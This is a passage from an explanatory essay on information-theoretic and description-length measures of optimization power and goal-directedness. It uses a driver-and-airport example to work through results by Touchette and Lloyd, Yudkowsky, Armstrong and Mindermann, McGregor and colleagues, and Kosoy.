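Control theory nevertheless has a theorem that seems to limit each observed bit to one bit of benefit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare open-loop controllers, which act without observing the system's state, with closed-loop controllers, which can observe it. They prove that

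ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_closed is the number of bits by which a closed-loop controller reduces the entropy of the system. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the controller's action C, which is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X.

The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind ones. Touchette and Lloyd explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that, on the occasions when the controller takes a particular action, it does the same as a blind controller that always takes that action. On those occasions it can't reduce entropy by more than ΔH_open. The only further reduction comes from having sorted the initial states by action, which reduces entropy by at most I(X; C) bits.

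Their bound also gives a minimum rate at which a controller must gather information about an unstable system. If the uncertainty about the state doubles at each step whatever action the controller takes, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step to keep that uncertainty from growing.

This is true even of the machine with the 999-digit display, because the theorem measures how uncertain the result is, while the machine's 500 bits measure how many different results the operator can choose. Once she has settled on a display, operating the machine without seeing the coin leaves two equally likely results, her display or the zeros. Seeing the coin removes that 1 bit of uncertainty, but it increases her control by about 500 bits.

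The theorem also uses a very generous baseline for blind controllers. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, stresses that ΔH_open is the maximum over every possible initial distribution, not just the one the controller faces. In one of its examples, the state is five binary digits. If the action matches the state, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random.

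Suppose the state is initially one of two strings with equal probability. A controller that sees which string it is always produces 00000, which removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and adds about 2.5 bits. Observing one bit therefore gives a controller an advantage of about 3.5 bits over a blind one in the same position, even when measured in entropy. The theorem still holds because its baseline includes a blind controller that starts from a known state and adds no entropy.

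This makes the bound safe for inferring that a system uses information, but often weak. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a wrong guess leaves the five digits unchanged, and no blind controller can remove more than 1 bit. One controller reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. From this we can infer only that its actions carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the state, although they actually carry 4.

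Entropy doesn't take account of goals either. A driver who always parks at the first junction makes the end of the trip as predictable as one who always reaches the airport. We would prefer a bound on expected utility, or equally on expected code length in Wentworth's sense, and *Proof Explained* lists a result of this kind as an open problem. (*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with broadening the original analysis to general convex cost functions.)

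Simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work, because no driver could then beat the baseline of a blind driver who can choose her starting point, however much she learned from watching the road. The blind driver gets the utility gain from the best single combination of starting point and action, and no driver's average gain can exceed that.

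## Goals as short descriptions of behaviour

Wentworth's builders change the world until it fits a short description. We can also ask whether a goal gives a short description of what an agent did. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky supposes that thirty coin tosses produce a random-looking string and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers with his test of message length, which requires that describing the result by the goal save more bits than it takes to state the goal.

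A message that mentions a goal has two parts. The first part states the goal, what the agent knows about its environment, and the planner, which is the procedure that turns the goal and that knowledge into a policy. The receiver can use these to work out what the agent would do, or at least narrow it down. The second part specifies any behaviour the first part doesn't explain, such as a choice between equally good options or a mistake.

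### Five bits saved on the way to the airport

Sending the driver's route letter by letter takes 10 bits. Suppose the receiver knows the roads and eight equally likely places a driver might be heading for. Naming the airport then takes 3 bits. Four routes lead there, so identifying the one she took requires 2 more. The total is 5 bits, 5 fewer than sending the route by letter.

The saving equals her optimization power, 8 bits, minus the 3 bits that the goal costs. This is no coincidence. If there are N equally likely routes, M of them at least as good as hers, and naming the goal costs K bits, then

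saving = log₂ N − (K + log₂ M) = log₂ (N/M) − K.

The term log₂ (N/M) is her optimization power against a uniform baseline, so with that baseline the two families of measures differ only by the number of bits needed to describe the goal. The identity also holds for other baselines if we use the baseline's own code both for the direct message and for the part that the goal leaves open, because the probability of her exact route then cancels out.

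"She reached the airport" states both a goal and how well she did. When a goal ranks many outcomes, we have to encode the goal and how well the agent did separately. In the earlier example with eight outcomes, learning that an agent reached one of the best two outcomes shortens the rest of the message from 3 bits to 1. But picking that cut-off from eight equally likely ones takes 3 bits, more than the 2 bits it saves. A statement about an agent's power usually shortens the total message only when it covers several observations.

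We only have to name the goal once, so after n trips to the airport the saving is 8n − 3 bits. Another goal might be just as hard to reach by chance but take 20 bits to name. Naming it would make the description of a single trip 12 bits longer, and would only save bits once there were at least three trips.

A goal can still shorten our description of a driver's route if she sometimes fails to reach it. If she arrives nine times in ten, we need an average of 0.47 bits to say whether she arrived, then 2 bits for the route if she did and 10 if she didn't. The total is about 3.3 bits per trip, a saving of 6.7. Garrabrant's measure, applied to her chances of arriving, also gives 6.7 bits if we reverse the direction of its KL divergence.

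Yudkowsky described this as bookkeeping. We use some of our evidence to support the hypothesis that there is an optimizer at all, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power, and what remains should be more than we used. Suppose we think only one car in four is heading anywhere in particular. Saying that this car is one of them takes 2 bits. Of the 8 bits from the first trip, 2 go to the existence of a goal and 3 to its identity, which leaves 3. Every later trip adds 8.

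### Paying for the map and the planner

So far the receiver has known the roads, and has known that drivers take routes that lead where they want to go. If not, we have to send both. Suppose the planner takes 20 bits and a road map takes 300. (These figures are invented, and real ones would be much larger.)

| What we have to send | Fixed cost | Saved after 1 trip | After 10 trips | After 100 trips |
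|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 3 | 5 | 77 | 797 |
| The goal and the planner | 23 | −15 | 57 | 777 |
| The goal, the planner and the map | 323 | −315 | −243 | 477 |

If we count everything, including the map and planner, the description that uses a goal first becomes shorter on the 41st trip. Whether we should count everything depends on what the receiver already has. The same map and planner also work for every other driver in town, so in a description of the whole town's traffic, each driver would account for only a small share of their length. Crediting people with goals may feel so easy because we already have a rough planner in our heads and reuse it for everyone we meet. The 20 bits also depend on the choice of universal machine. On a machine with a built-in route-finder, the planner takes almost no bits to describe.

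The map has to show what the driver believes, which may be wrong. If she hasn't heard that a bridge is closed, she will drive up to it and turn back. On an up-to-date map, that detour is an unexplained mistake that we have to spell out. Saying that she thinks the bridge is open might take fewer bits. We have to count those bits too, because otherwise we could explain any route by adding enough false beliefs.

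### The coin that always lands heads

A goal can save bits and still be the wrong description. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore also requires that no description without the goal saves more, and gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads. Listing a hundred tosses takes 100 bits. "It wants heads" might take 1 bit for the side and 20 for the planner, which saves 79. "It always lands heads" needs no planner, so if "always" takes 5 bits and the side again takes 1, it saves 94.

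The driver has a rival description of this kind too. Choosing 4 routes out of 1,024 takes about 35 bits, so we could say that she always takes one of these four and never mention the airport, the map or the planner. That is far shorter than the 323-bit description based on her goal, but it covers only one starting point. Each time she starts from a different part of town, we need another 35 bits for a new list, while the goal, the planner and the map stay the same. By the tenth starting point the lists take 354 bits, so the description based on her goal is shorter.

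This result fits Yudkowsky's rule of thumb. He thought explaining a system as an optimizer would work better than explaining its mechanism when disturbing the system ruins our predictions of its steps but not our prediction of a narrow outcome. If the driver starts from a new place, we mispredict the steps but can still predict where the driver ends up. A new starting point doesn't have this effect on the coin, because the coin has no intermediate steps to predict.

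He added that both conditions concern the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts and might not need to describe it as having goals. A receiver with a complete model of the driver's brain can compute her turns, so naming her goal would not shorten the message. If the receiver had no such model, we would have to send it first.

### Goals made to measure

Any behaviour at all is optimal for the goal "do exactly this". If we ignored the length of a goal's description, every system would pursue one such goal perfectly. Subtracting that length removes the gain. The goal of producing one particular string of thirty tosses saves 30 bits but takes 30 bits to state. The goal of taking the route LRRLLRLLRR gives the driver 10 bits of optimization power but takes 10 bits to state, before we count the bits needed to describe a planner. If we less blatantly add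 three random routes to hers and declare all four to be the target, she scores 8 bits, but naming an arbitrary set of four routes takes 35.

The charge even protects us if we search through every possible goal after seeing the route. Suppose we fix a code for goals in advance, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A goal that costs K bits can save s bits only if the optimization power is at least K + s, and a coin-tossing driver achieves this with a probability of at most 2^(−K−s). The sum of 2^(−K) over all the codewords can't exceed 1, so the chance that any goal whatever saves s bits is at most 2^(−s). Somebody who tries every goal will credit a coin-tosser with a saving of 5 bits at most once in 32 trips. (If goals have several cut-offs, each cut-off needs its own codeword.)

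Contrived goals would remain even if we ruled out goals about an agent's own actions. For example, "the car passes these ten places in this order" is a goal about the world, but it is just as contrived.

The charge is harder to apply when the behaviour already has a short description. Suppose we know which route the driver would take from each of 100 starting points, and that she always picks the alphabetically first of the four good ones. A table of her routes takes 1,000 bits, while the goal, planner and map take 323 bits and account for every route. A reward function could give her reward only while she follows the table exactly. Instead of storing the table, a program for this function can compute it from the airport, the planner and the map, then check her turns against it. The whole program takes perhaps 333 bits.

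Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, proposed calling a policy goal-directed when it is much more complex than the goal that explains it. Someone objected that a short wrapper program turns the contrived reward function back into the policy, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy agreed that this is true of contrived reward functions and said it is why the proposal excludes them. Other reward functions can be far simpler than the policy. For our driver, the policy takes 323 bits to describe. The contrived goal takes 333 bits, so there is no gap, while "Reach the airport" takes 3 bits, which leaves a gap of 320.

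This answers the objection as long as we count only the goal's bits. If we count the whole message, the objection applies to natural goals as well, because every computable planner is a wrapper that returns the policy when given the airport and the map. The policy's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most a few bits more than the combined length of the goal, planner and map. Kosoy had made this point in the original proposal. A description in terms of a goal may still be the shortest one. The driver's 677 bits are a saving over the table of routes, not over the policy's shortest description.

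To get a positive score from the whole message, we need to compare it with something other than the shortest program. We can compare it with a plain listing of the behaviour, as above, or penalize programs for computing time, as one of Kosoy's scores does. Such a penalty counts against a short program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, which would never finish a game in practice.

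### Degenerate pairs

As a complete explanation of the driver's behaviour, the contrived reward function is almost as short as her real goal. The real goal takes 323 bits, including its planner and map, while the contrived one takes 333 bits plus a trivial planner that follows the reward one step at a time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this happens in general. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, give or take some random error. But real people make systematic mistakes, so we would have to infer their planner p, which here includes all their biases, along with their reward function R. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose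 that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Any reward function then fits any policy π, because we can always choose a planner that returns π whatever its input. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't resolve this ambiguity in the usual way, by preferring simple explanations, because three absurd planner-reward pairs are about as simple as any pair that produces π.

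| Pair | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|
| A planner that always returns π, with zero reward | She wants nothing and would take these routes whatever she wanted |
| A greedy planner, with a reward for each action in π | All she wants is to make each of these turns |
| An anti-greedy planner, with a penalty for each action in π | She hates making each of these turns and always does what she hates most |

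The proof compares the length of each pair with that of the policy π. Running the planner on the reward function recovers π from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be more than a few bits shorter than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few bits of extra code, so it is within a few bits of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann make "a few" precise by calling a programming language c-reasonable if the operations that convert one pair into another never add more than c bits. The result holds only for languages with a small c. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the genuine pair is a single symbol and all the others are extremely long.

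Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the genuine pair gives another rival. The reversed planner does with any reward function what the original would do with its negative, so the two reversals cancel and the policy stays the same. The driver would then want to stay away from the airport but plan so badly that she arrives every time. An assistant that accepted this interpretation would try to keep her from her flight. The description of this pair is longer than that of the genuine pair by about two minus signs.

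The argument's final claim is that the genuine pair is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with qualitative reasons. A genuine pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A genuine pair would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one answer over another adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

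### Can simplicity still find the goal?

One critic disputed the conjecture, arguing that the genuine pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy, because the policy is complex too. The absurd pairs would then have to contain the genuine pair, just as the contrived reward function contains the airport, the planner and the map, so they would be slightly longer.

Armstrong replied that the genuine pair determines a second complicated object, the person's bias in every situation, whereas for the absurd pairs that bias is zero everywhere or the same at every step. Specifying the person's biases takes extra bits unless they follow from the policy in some simple way. Nobody has found such a way, and he took this as evidence that none exists.

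The critic is right that the conjecture is unproved, and it fails for our driver, who has no biases. But simplicity still doesn't reliably pick out the genuine pair. Even if that pair is the simplest, it is only a few bits shorter than its own reversal, and a different universal machine could make the reversal shorter. More data wouldn't widen the gap, because both pairs already predict everything she would do, whereas a wrong theory usually needs more patches as observations come in.

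The critic also thought the argument proved too much, since it seems to work equally well against physics. We could say that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. Yet physicists do separate laws from initial conditions, partly because they can set up different initial conditions and see which regularities persist. To do the same for the driver, we would have to change what she wants while leaving her planner alone. Paying her to drive somewhere else doesn't do this, because her response to payment is already part of her policy.

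Asking a person about her goals isn't enough to identify them, because her answers are also behaviour, and one of the simplest readings treats every such answer as a move in pursuit of some other goal. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which we wouldn't take as literal information. To infer her goals, we also need what he and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "this example of anchoring is a bias". We can't establish these assumptions by observing behaviour. Since people largely agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must already share some of them.

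In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a machine needs only a few labelled examples to learn roughly what a preference is, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, looks formally very much like a taste, and the moral preference for purity uses some of the same mechanisms as disgust. A commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both, any difference must come from bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions needed, but it is itself an assumption, and it can't detect a bias that affects both equally.

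Optimization power minus the cost of the goal does distinguish the driver's goal from its rivals. A random table of routes would get her to the airport from all 100 starting points with probability 2^(−800), so "reach the airport" scores 800 − 3 = 797 bits. "Do exactly this" scores 1,000 − 333 = 667. Wanting nothing scores 0 at best, because every result is equally good. Wanting to avoid the airport scores −3, since any policy does at least as well by that standard as one that always arrives. (If her table had a program of fewer than about 190 bits, "do exactly this" would come first, much as "always heads" does for the coin.)

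This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the score itself relies on a normative assumption, that agents are good at getting what they want. The assumption is reasonable for a driver who always arrives, but if we applied the score to a smoker who keeps trying to quit smoking, it would favour the conclusion that he wants to smoke.

### Which behaviour a goal can specify

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) examines which goals and beliefs we could consistently attribute to a system, given its complete input-output behaviour, without penalising goals for their description length. It represents both the goals and the beliefs by a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that sometimes emits a success signal, which the system needn't be able to detect. A teleo-environment is a permissible reading of the system if no other policy would have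 a better chance of at least one success in it. It needn't resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system supposedly believes about them.

Every system has at least one such reading, because if success never comes whatever the system does, all policies do equally well and are therefore optimal. A goal and beliefs fully specify the behaviour only when a single policy is optimal for that teleo-environment. The policies that can be singled out in this way are exactly the deterministic ones.

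McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is the only best one in some environment exactly when it is deterministic. A policy that acts at random is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random policy is never the only best one. For a deterministic policy, they construct an environment that gives a random observation and a 3/4 chance of success at every step. Once a system departs from the policy, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually, but one that departs from it has some chance of failing, which is 1/4 if it departs at the first step and about one in a million if it departs at the tenth.

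The testing environment is a rigorous version of the goal "do exactly this". McGregor and colleagues call their result in a sense a no-go theorem for recognizing agents by their behaviour, and present it as a challenge to the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues. The result defeats any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour. A test that also counts the bits needed to describe the goal can still work, because the testing environment has to contain a copy of the policy, so describing it takes about as many bits as it explains. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine which of the permissible readings are better, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on what an agent can compute or remember.

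We also don't need to attribute a new goal after every step. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. We update it on what the system has sensed and done, and on the assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet. Only one success counts, so a system that may have succeeded already loses nothing by acting as if it hadn't.

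Limits on memory change these results. McGregor and colleagues adapt a standard puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants to leave at the second but can't remember whether she has passed any. If she always exits, she leaves at the first, and if she never exits, she drives on forever. If she exits with probability e, she succeeds with probability (1 − e)·e, which is highest when e is 1/2. For a driver with no memory, the single best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at every exit. An observer who knows her goal still needs 1 bit per exit to record what she does, the same as for a driver with no goal.

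## Scoring a policy against random policies and charging for the goal

Subtracting the goal's description length from optimization power separated the driver's real goal from the other candidate goals. Kosoy reached a very similar score while developing a theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about. She compares the agent's policy with random policies, much as Yudkowsky suggested scoring a plan by how rarely a random plan has an expected utility at least as high.

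Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), define the score in terms of losses:

g = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(π*)], with π drawn from ξ.

Here π* is the policy that the agent's program actually follows, ξ is a baseline distribution over policies, and L(π) is the loss we would expect if the program followed π instead. Low losses are good, so the formula counts the random policies that do at least as well as the agent's. (Kosoy and Appel leave the base of the logarithm open, but it has to be 2 if we want to subtract a program length in bits.) With utilities in place of losses, the inequality turns round:

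g(π*|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)].

An early summary of Kosoy's work kept the ≤ sign when it switched to utilities, until a reader pointed out that a good agent would then score close to zero. With a coin-tossing baseline, g for the driver's trip to the airport is again 8 bits.

### From a score to a posterior

The 2021 definition takes the loss function as given. Kosoy needed to find the goal as well for PreDCA, her 2022 proposal for an AI that works out what its user wants from what the user has done. She therefore subtracted the goal's complexity, which gives the agency score:

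agency score = g(π*|U) − K(U).

The same two terms give a probability for each utility function the agent might have:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)] = 2^(g − K(U)).

The most probable goal is therefore the one with the highest agency score, and each extra bit doubles a goal's probability. For one trip by the driver, "reach the airport" scores 8 − 3 = 5 bits, "take exactly this route" scores 10 − 10 = 0, and "avoid the airport" scores 0 − 3 = −3. Reaching the airport is therefore 32 times as probable a goal as taking the exact route and 256 times as probable as avoiding the airport.

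Kosoy was fairly optimistic that some formula along these lines is correct, but described this one as her best guess after a short time thinking about it. The formula isn't quite Bayes' rule, which needs the probability that an agent with goal U would follow each policy. For every goal, these probabilities have to add up to 1. If we take them to be ξ(π) · 2^g, as the formula suggests, they add up to almost 2 for "reach the airport" and about 7.5 for a goal that ranks all 1,024 routes without ties. The finely ranked goal therefore gets an advantage of almost 2 bits over "reach the airport" that the evidence doesn't justify. Dividing by each goal's total removes this advantage, but the total may be infinite if there are infinitely many policies and no ties.

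### The stuck steering wheel

The choice of ξ matters much more than this correction. Suppose a car's steering wheel is stuck so that it turns left at every junction. Only one of the 1,024 possible routes is LLLLLLLLLL, so under a uniform baseline the car scores 10 bits for the goal "always left". If this very simple goal takes 2 bits to describe, the car's agency score is 8. The driver scores 5, so the broken car counts as more of an agent than the driver.

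We can fix this by giving simple policies more weight. Take a code with three kinds of message:

- 00 stands for always turning left.
- 01 stands for always turning right.
- 1 followed by ten letters, at one bit each, stands for any route at all.

If we feed random bits to this code, "always left" comes up about a quarter of the time, so the stuck wheel's g is 2 bits and its agency score is about zero. The four airport routes each have a probability of 1/2,048, assuming none is all left or all right, for a total of 1/512. The driver's g is therefore 9 bits and her agency score is 6.

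Kosoy and Appel recommend a simplicity prior for ξ, and the same argument works in general with that prior. The policy π* does at least as well as itself, so g can't exceed −log₂ of its weight under ξ, which is K(π*) plus a constant. The agency score therefore can't exceed K(π*) − K(U) by more than a constant. For the goal "do exactly this", K(U) is at least about K(π*), so the score is at most about zero.

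### A goal as long as a brain

A commenter on PreDCA raised the same problem about people. If the baseline is uniform over action sequences, then once someone has taken more actions than it takes bits to describe their brain, we seem forced to conclude that they want to act exactly as that brain would.

The driver shows how this happens. After 100 starting points, "reach the airport" was 130 bits ahead of the contrived 333-bit goal, "do exactly this". But each new starting point adds 10 bits to the contrived goal's score and only 8 to the airport's, so the contrived goal leads after 165 starting points. More evidence makes the inference worse because the contrived goal's score includes bits for predicting which of the four good routes she takes, a habit that has nothing to do with what she wants.

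Another commenter thought the overfitted goal would win even without the condition on the brain's length. Suppose N actions are available at each step. According to the commenter, specifying one more action adds one symbol to the goal's program, so K(U) rises by 1, while the chance that a random policy matches falls by a factor of N. For N greater than 2, the posterior probability would then grow without limit.

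This step is wrong because K is measured in bits, and picking one of N equally likely actions takes log₂ N bits, not 1. With eight actions to choose from, each further action in the list adds 3 bits to both g and K(U), and these cancel. An arbitrary list of actions therefore gains nothing, however long it is. The overfitted goal wins only if some program much shorter than the list generates the actions, as a brain does, so the original condition was needed.

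The same commenter noted that a simplicity prior solves the problem, and here the argument holds. The driver's policy takes 323 bits to describe, so her g can't be much more than 323 for any goal. "Do exactly this" therefore scores at most about 323 − 333 = −10, however many starting points we add. "Reach the airport" can score up to 323 − 3 = 320, and it reaches that score if no simpler policy gets her there every time.

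Another objection to PreDCA applies even when the goals aren't contrived. Suppose one utility function values certain chemical states in the brain, and another values what people would consider happiness after much more thought. Human behaviour might serve both about equally well. If the chemical one is 50 bits simpler, the posterior favours it by a factor of 2^50. A simplicity prior over policies doesn't help, because g is the same for both goals.

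### A ceiling set by the environment

The simplicity prior creates a problem of its own. Consider a program that contains a description of the environment and a description of the goal, tries every possible policy, and then follows the best. If c is the length of the search procedure, the whole program is K(U) + K(environment) + c bits long, so the policy it finds has a weight of at least about 2 to the power of minus that length. This policy does at least as well as any agent. Hence

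g ≤ K(U) + K(environment) + c, and so agency score ≤ K(environment) + c.

The driver has reached this ceiling, since her 320 bits are the 300 bits of the road map plus the 20 bits of the planner. No driver could score more in that town, even if its roads formed a maze that took a lifetime to solve.

For example, suppose a lock opens only for a particular 1,000-bit number, which a fixed scrambling rule turns into a string of zeros, and nobody can find the number faster than by trying candidates one by one. Under a uniform baseline, entering the right number scores 1,000 bits. But it might take only 60 bits to describe the lock and its rule, 3 bits to describe the goal of opening it, and 20 bits to describe a search through every number. Together these make an 83-bit program that opens the lock, so under a simplicity prior the agency score, which subtracts the goal's 3 bits, can't exceed 80.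 The program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't affect its probability under the prior. Making the number a million bits long would hardly raise this limit.

The derivation assumes that a program can calculate how well each policy does and recognize the best, which is possible when the number of steps is finite and the environment is computable. Kosoy and Appel expected that g could take arbitrarily high finite values once they extended their theory to infinite time, where an agent might approach the best policy without reaching it. They left the proof as future work.

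### Charging for computation

Kosoy had encountered this ceiling in 2020, in the proposal that compared a policy's complexity with that of its goal. She addressed it with a measure called goal-directed intelligence, which counts computation as well as description length. A policy scores highly if finding it takes much more work than stating its goal.

She represents a policy as a machine with a finite memory, whose step-by-step operation is a circuit, and she supposes that some program writes out the circuit in advance. Her complexity measure C is a weighted sum of five costs:

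- the length of the program;
- the time the program takes to write the circuit;
- the memory it needs to do so;
- the time the finished circuit takes to run, measured by its size;
- the memory the circuit needs, measured by its depth or by the number of bits in its internal state, whichever is larger.

Kosoy compares writing the circuit to training an AI system, and running it to using the trained system. She takes logarithms of the times so that a brute-force search over n bits counts about as much as writing n bits into the program. The weights set how much each resource counts, and she suggests fixing the weight of program length at 1.

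A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least I if there are some beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ (complexity of ζ) + C(U) + I.

(Kosoy writes g for I too.) She calls ζ a prior, but it amounts to an environment in which to test the policy. She pointed out that if we fix ζ and U, this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies as the outcomes and 2^(−C) as the baseline, because the simplest successful policy usually accounts for most of the combined weight of all the successful policies.

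For the lock, we can compare the 83-bit search program with a program that contains the 1,000-bit number. Suppose we count only program length and the logarithm of running time, and that we count 60 bits for beliefs about the lock and 3 for the goal.

| Price per bit of log time | Cost of searching | Cost of storing the number | Goal-directed intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 1,000 | 20 |
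| 0.1 | 183 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 1 | 1,083 | 1,000 | 937 |

Penalizing time removes the ceiling, since at a penalty of 1 a longer number would give a higher score. But the same feat scores 20, 120 or 937 bits depending on a penalty we have to choose. Kosoy suggested instead finding the lowest penalty at which a policy becomes "perfect", meaning that no finite machine can match it.

The definition also doesn't distinguish someone who found the number from someone who read it on a slip of paper, because it considers the complexity of the simplest policy that would do as well, not how the agent got its policy. Hanson's objection about wealth therefore applies here too.

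### Hiding a policy in the agent's beliefs

The penalty for complex beliefs is meant to rule out another contrived explanation. We could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent expects disaster if it does anything else. Kosoy measures the complexity of the beliefs ζ by the divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ), where ζ₀ is a simplicity prior over environments, and concludes that this prevents cheating by encoding the policy in the beliefs.

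A commenter was puzzled by the formula, because the divergence is infinite whenever ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows. Kosoy replied that we may divide each environment into hypotheses however we like, and should use the division that gives the smallest divergence.

Under that definition the charge can be far too small. Take a list of 1,000 turns chosen by coin toss. Suppose the agent gives even odds to ζ₀ and to a second world where disaster follows the first departure from the list. Suppose also that its only goal is to avoid disaster, which takes 20 bits to describe. Following the list guarantees safety in the second world and has some chance of it in ζ₀. Departing from the list guarantees disaster in the second world, so any policy that does as well must reproduce all 1,000 turns, which takes about 1,000 bits. The agent gives ζ₀ a probability of one half, so D(ζ₀‖ζ) is at most 1 bit.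 The list of coin tosses therefore has a goal-directed intelligence of about 979 bits.

Reversing the divergence isn't enough, because only half of ζ's weight is on the contrived world. The charge is then at most about 500 bits, and the list still scores about 480. A better charge would be the logarithm of the largest factor by which any hypothesis's weight in ζ exceeds its weight in ζ₀. The contrived world's weight rises from about 2^(−1,000) to 1/2, so the charge would be 999 bits and the list's score would fall below zero. Charging for beliefs can therefore still work, but the printed formula doesn't do what Kosoy wanted.

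### Perfect policies that no program can follow

Kosoy later saw that the ceiling can disappear even if computation is unlimited. In the unbounded version of her measure, K replaces C, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a mixture of all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight. The mixture itself isn't computable, so no program can calculate exactly how well a policy does under it, which rules out the brute-force search that set the ceiling.

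A perfect policy in this version is one that no computable policy can match, so it must be uncomputable. Every computable policy has a finite score. As Kosoy and Appel note, an agent's intelligence relative to the Solomonoff prior can't exceed the agent's Kolmogorov complexity, for the same reason that g couldn't exceed the length of the driver's policy.

This puts short programs at a disadvantage, however well they perform. Kosoy returned to the unbounded measure, under the name ADAM, in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023), an overview of her research programme. A commenter there considered approximations to AIXI that improve as a setting n increases. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximizes expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. A fast-growing function such as Ackermann's can specify an enormous n in very few bits. If the general algorithm takes 1,000 bits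 and n takes 30, the agent scores at most about 1,030 bits on its goal, even if it outperforms every agent ever built. If the goal is also simple, the whole program is short, so no other goal can give the agent a much higher score.

The commenter presented this as a heuristic argument. Kosoy agreed, said she was well aware of the point, and expected the unbounded measure to be only a toy model. For realistic agents, she referred back to the version that penalizes computation. In that version the approximation would receive a very large penalty, because even the logarithm of its running time is enormous.

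Another exchange under the same overview was about agents with a fixed number of internal states. Listing what an agent with n states does in each of them takes on the order of n log n bits, which limits its score. A commenter tried to prove a much lower limit with a policy that tests every machine up to some size and imitates the best one. Kosoy replied that no program can do the testing, because performance under the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. The commenter had also suggested requiring that a program can always tell which of two utilities is higher. Kosoy thought utility could then depend on only finitely many steps, so the best policy would have a finite description and the ceiling on scores would return.

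### Changing the universal machine

Kosoy's case for her measure over an older one rests on how much the choice of universal machine matters. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, between 0 and 1, of policy π in environment μ. AIXI has the highest score by definition. But Kosoy points out that on some universal machines AIXI becomes computable, or even stupid. It may repeat one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell.

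The stuck steering wheel can score well with such a machine. Suppose the machine gives half of the total weight to a world that pays the full reward for always turning left but pays nothing after the first right turn. The stuck wheel then scores at least 1/2. A very intelligent agent that begins with a right turn gets nothing in that world, so it can score at most 1/2 overall.

Kosoy claims that changing the machine shifts her score by at most a constant. For fixed beliefs, this follows because the score subtracts a goal's complexity from a policy's. If the change shifts every complexity by at most 300 bits, the score changes by at most 600. An agent that scores a million bits keeps nearly all of them on any such machine, and a perfect agent is perfect on every universal machine. Legg and Hutter's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the same change can alter their weights by a factor of up to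 2^300, which can reorder the agents completely.

Only very high scores have this advantage. An allowance of 600 bits is larger than the driver's 320 and far larger than the few bits that separate her from the stuck wheel. For systems as simple as these, we have to choose a machine and justify the choice, as with the three-part code for routes.

### Conjectures about intelligent policies

In 2020, Kosoy listed several problems to work on, including a conjecture that intelligence is unlikely to arise by chance. More precisely, if we draw policies at random from a distribution, their average intelligence should be at most proportional to the complexity of that distribution.

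In a fixed environment, the earlier limit on what a coin-tosser can gain by searching through every goal extends to the agency score for any ξ. If a policy is drawn from ξ, the chance that some goal gives it an agency score of s or more is at most 2^(−s). If it is drawn from another distribution that makes no policy more than 2^k times as probable as ξ does, the chance is at most 2^(k−s), and the best score averages at most k + 1.44 bits. The coin-tossing driver is an example with k = 1, because the three-part code gives every route at least half the probability that coin tossing does. If ξ is a simplicity prior that includes random policies, k stays close to the complexity of the distribution we draw from.

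She also asked for a hierarchy theorem, which would show that policies exist at each of a series of increasing levels of intelligence. In addition, she asked how much computation it takes to evaluate a policy's intelligence or to produce a policy with a given level of intelligence.

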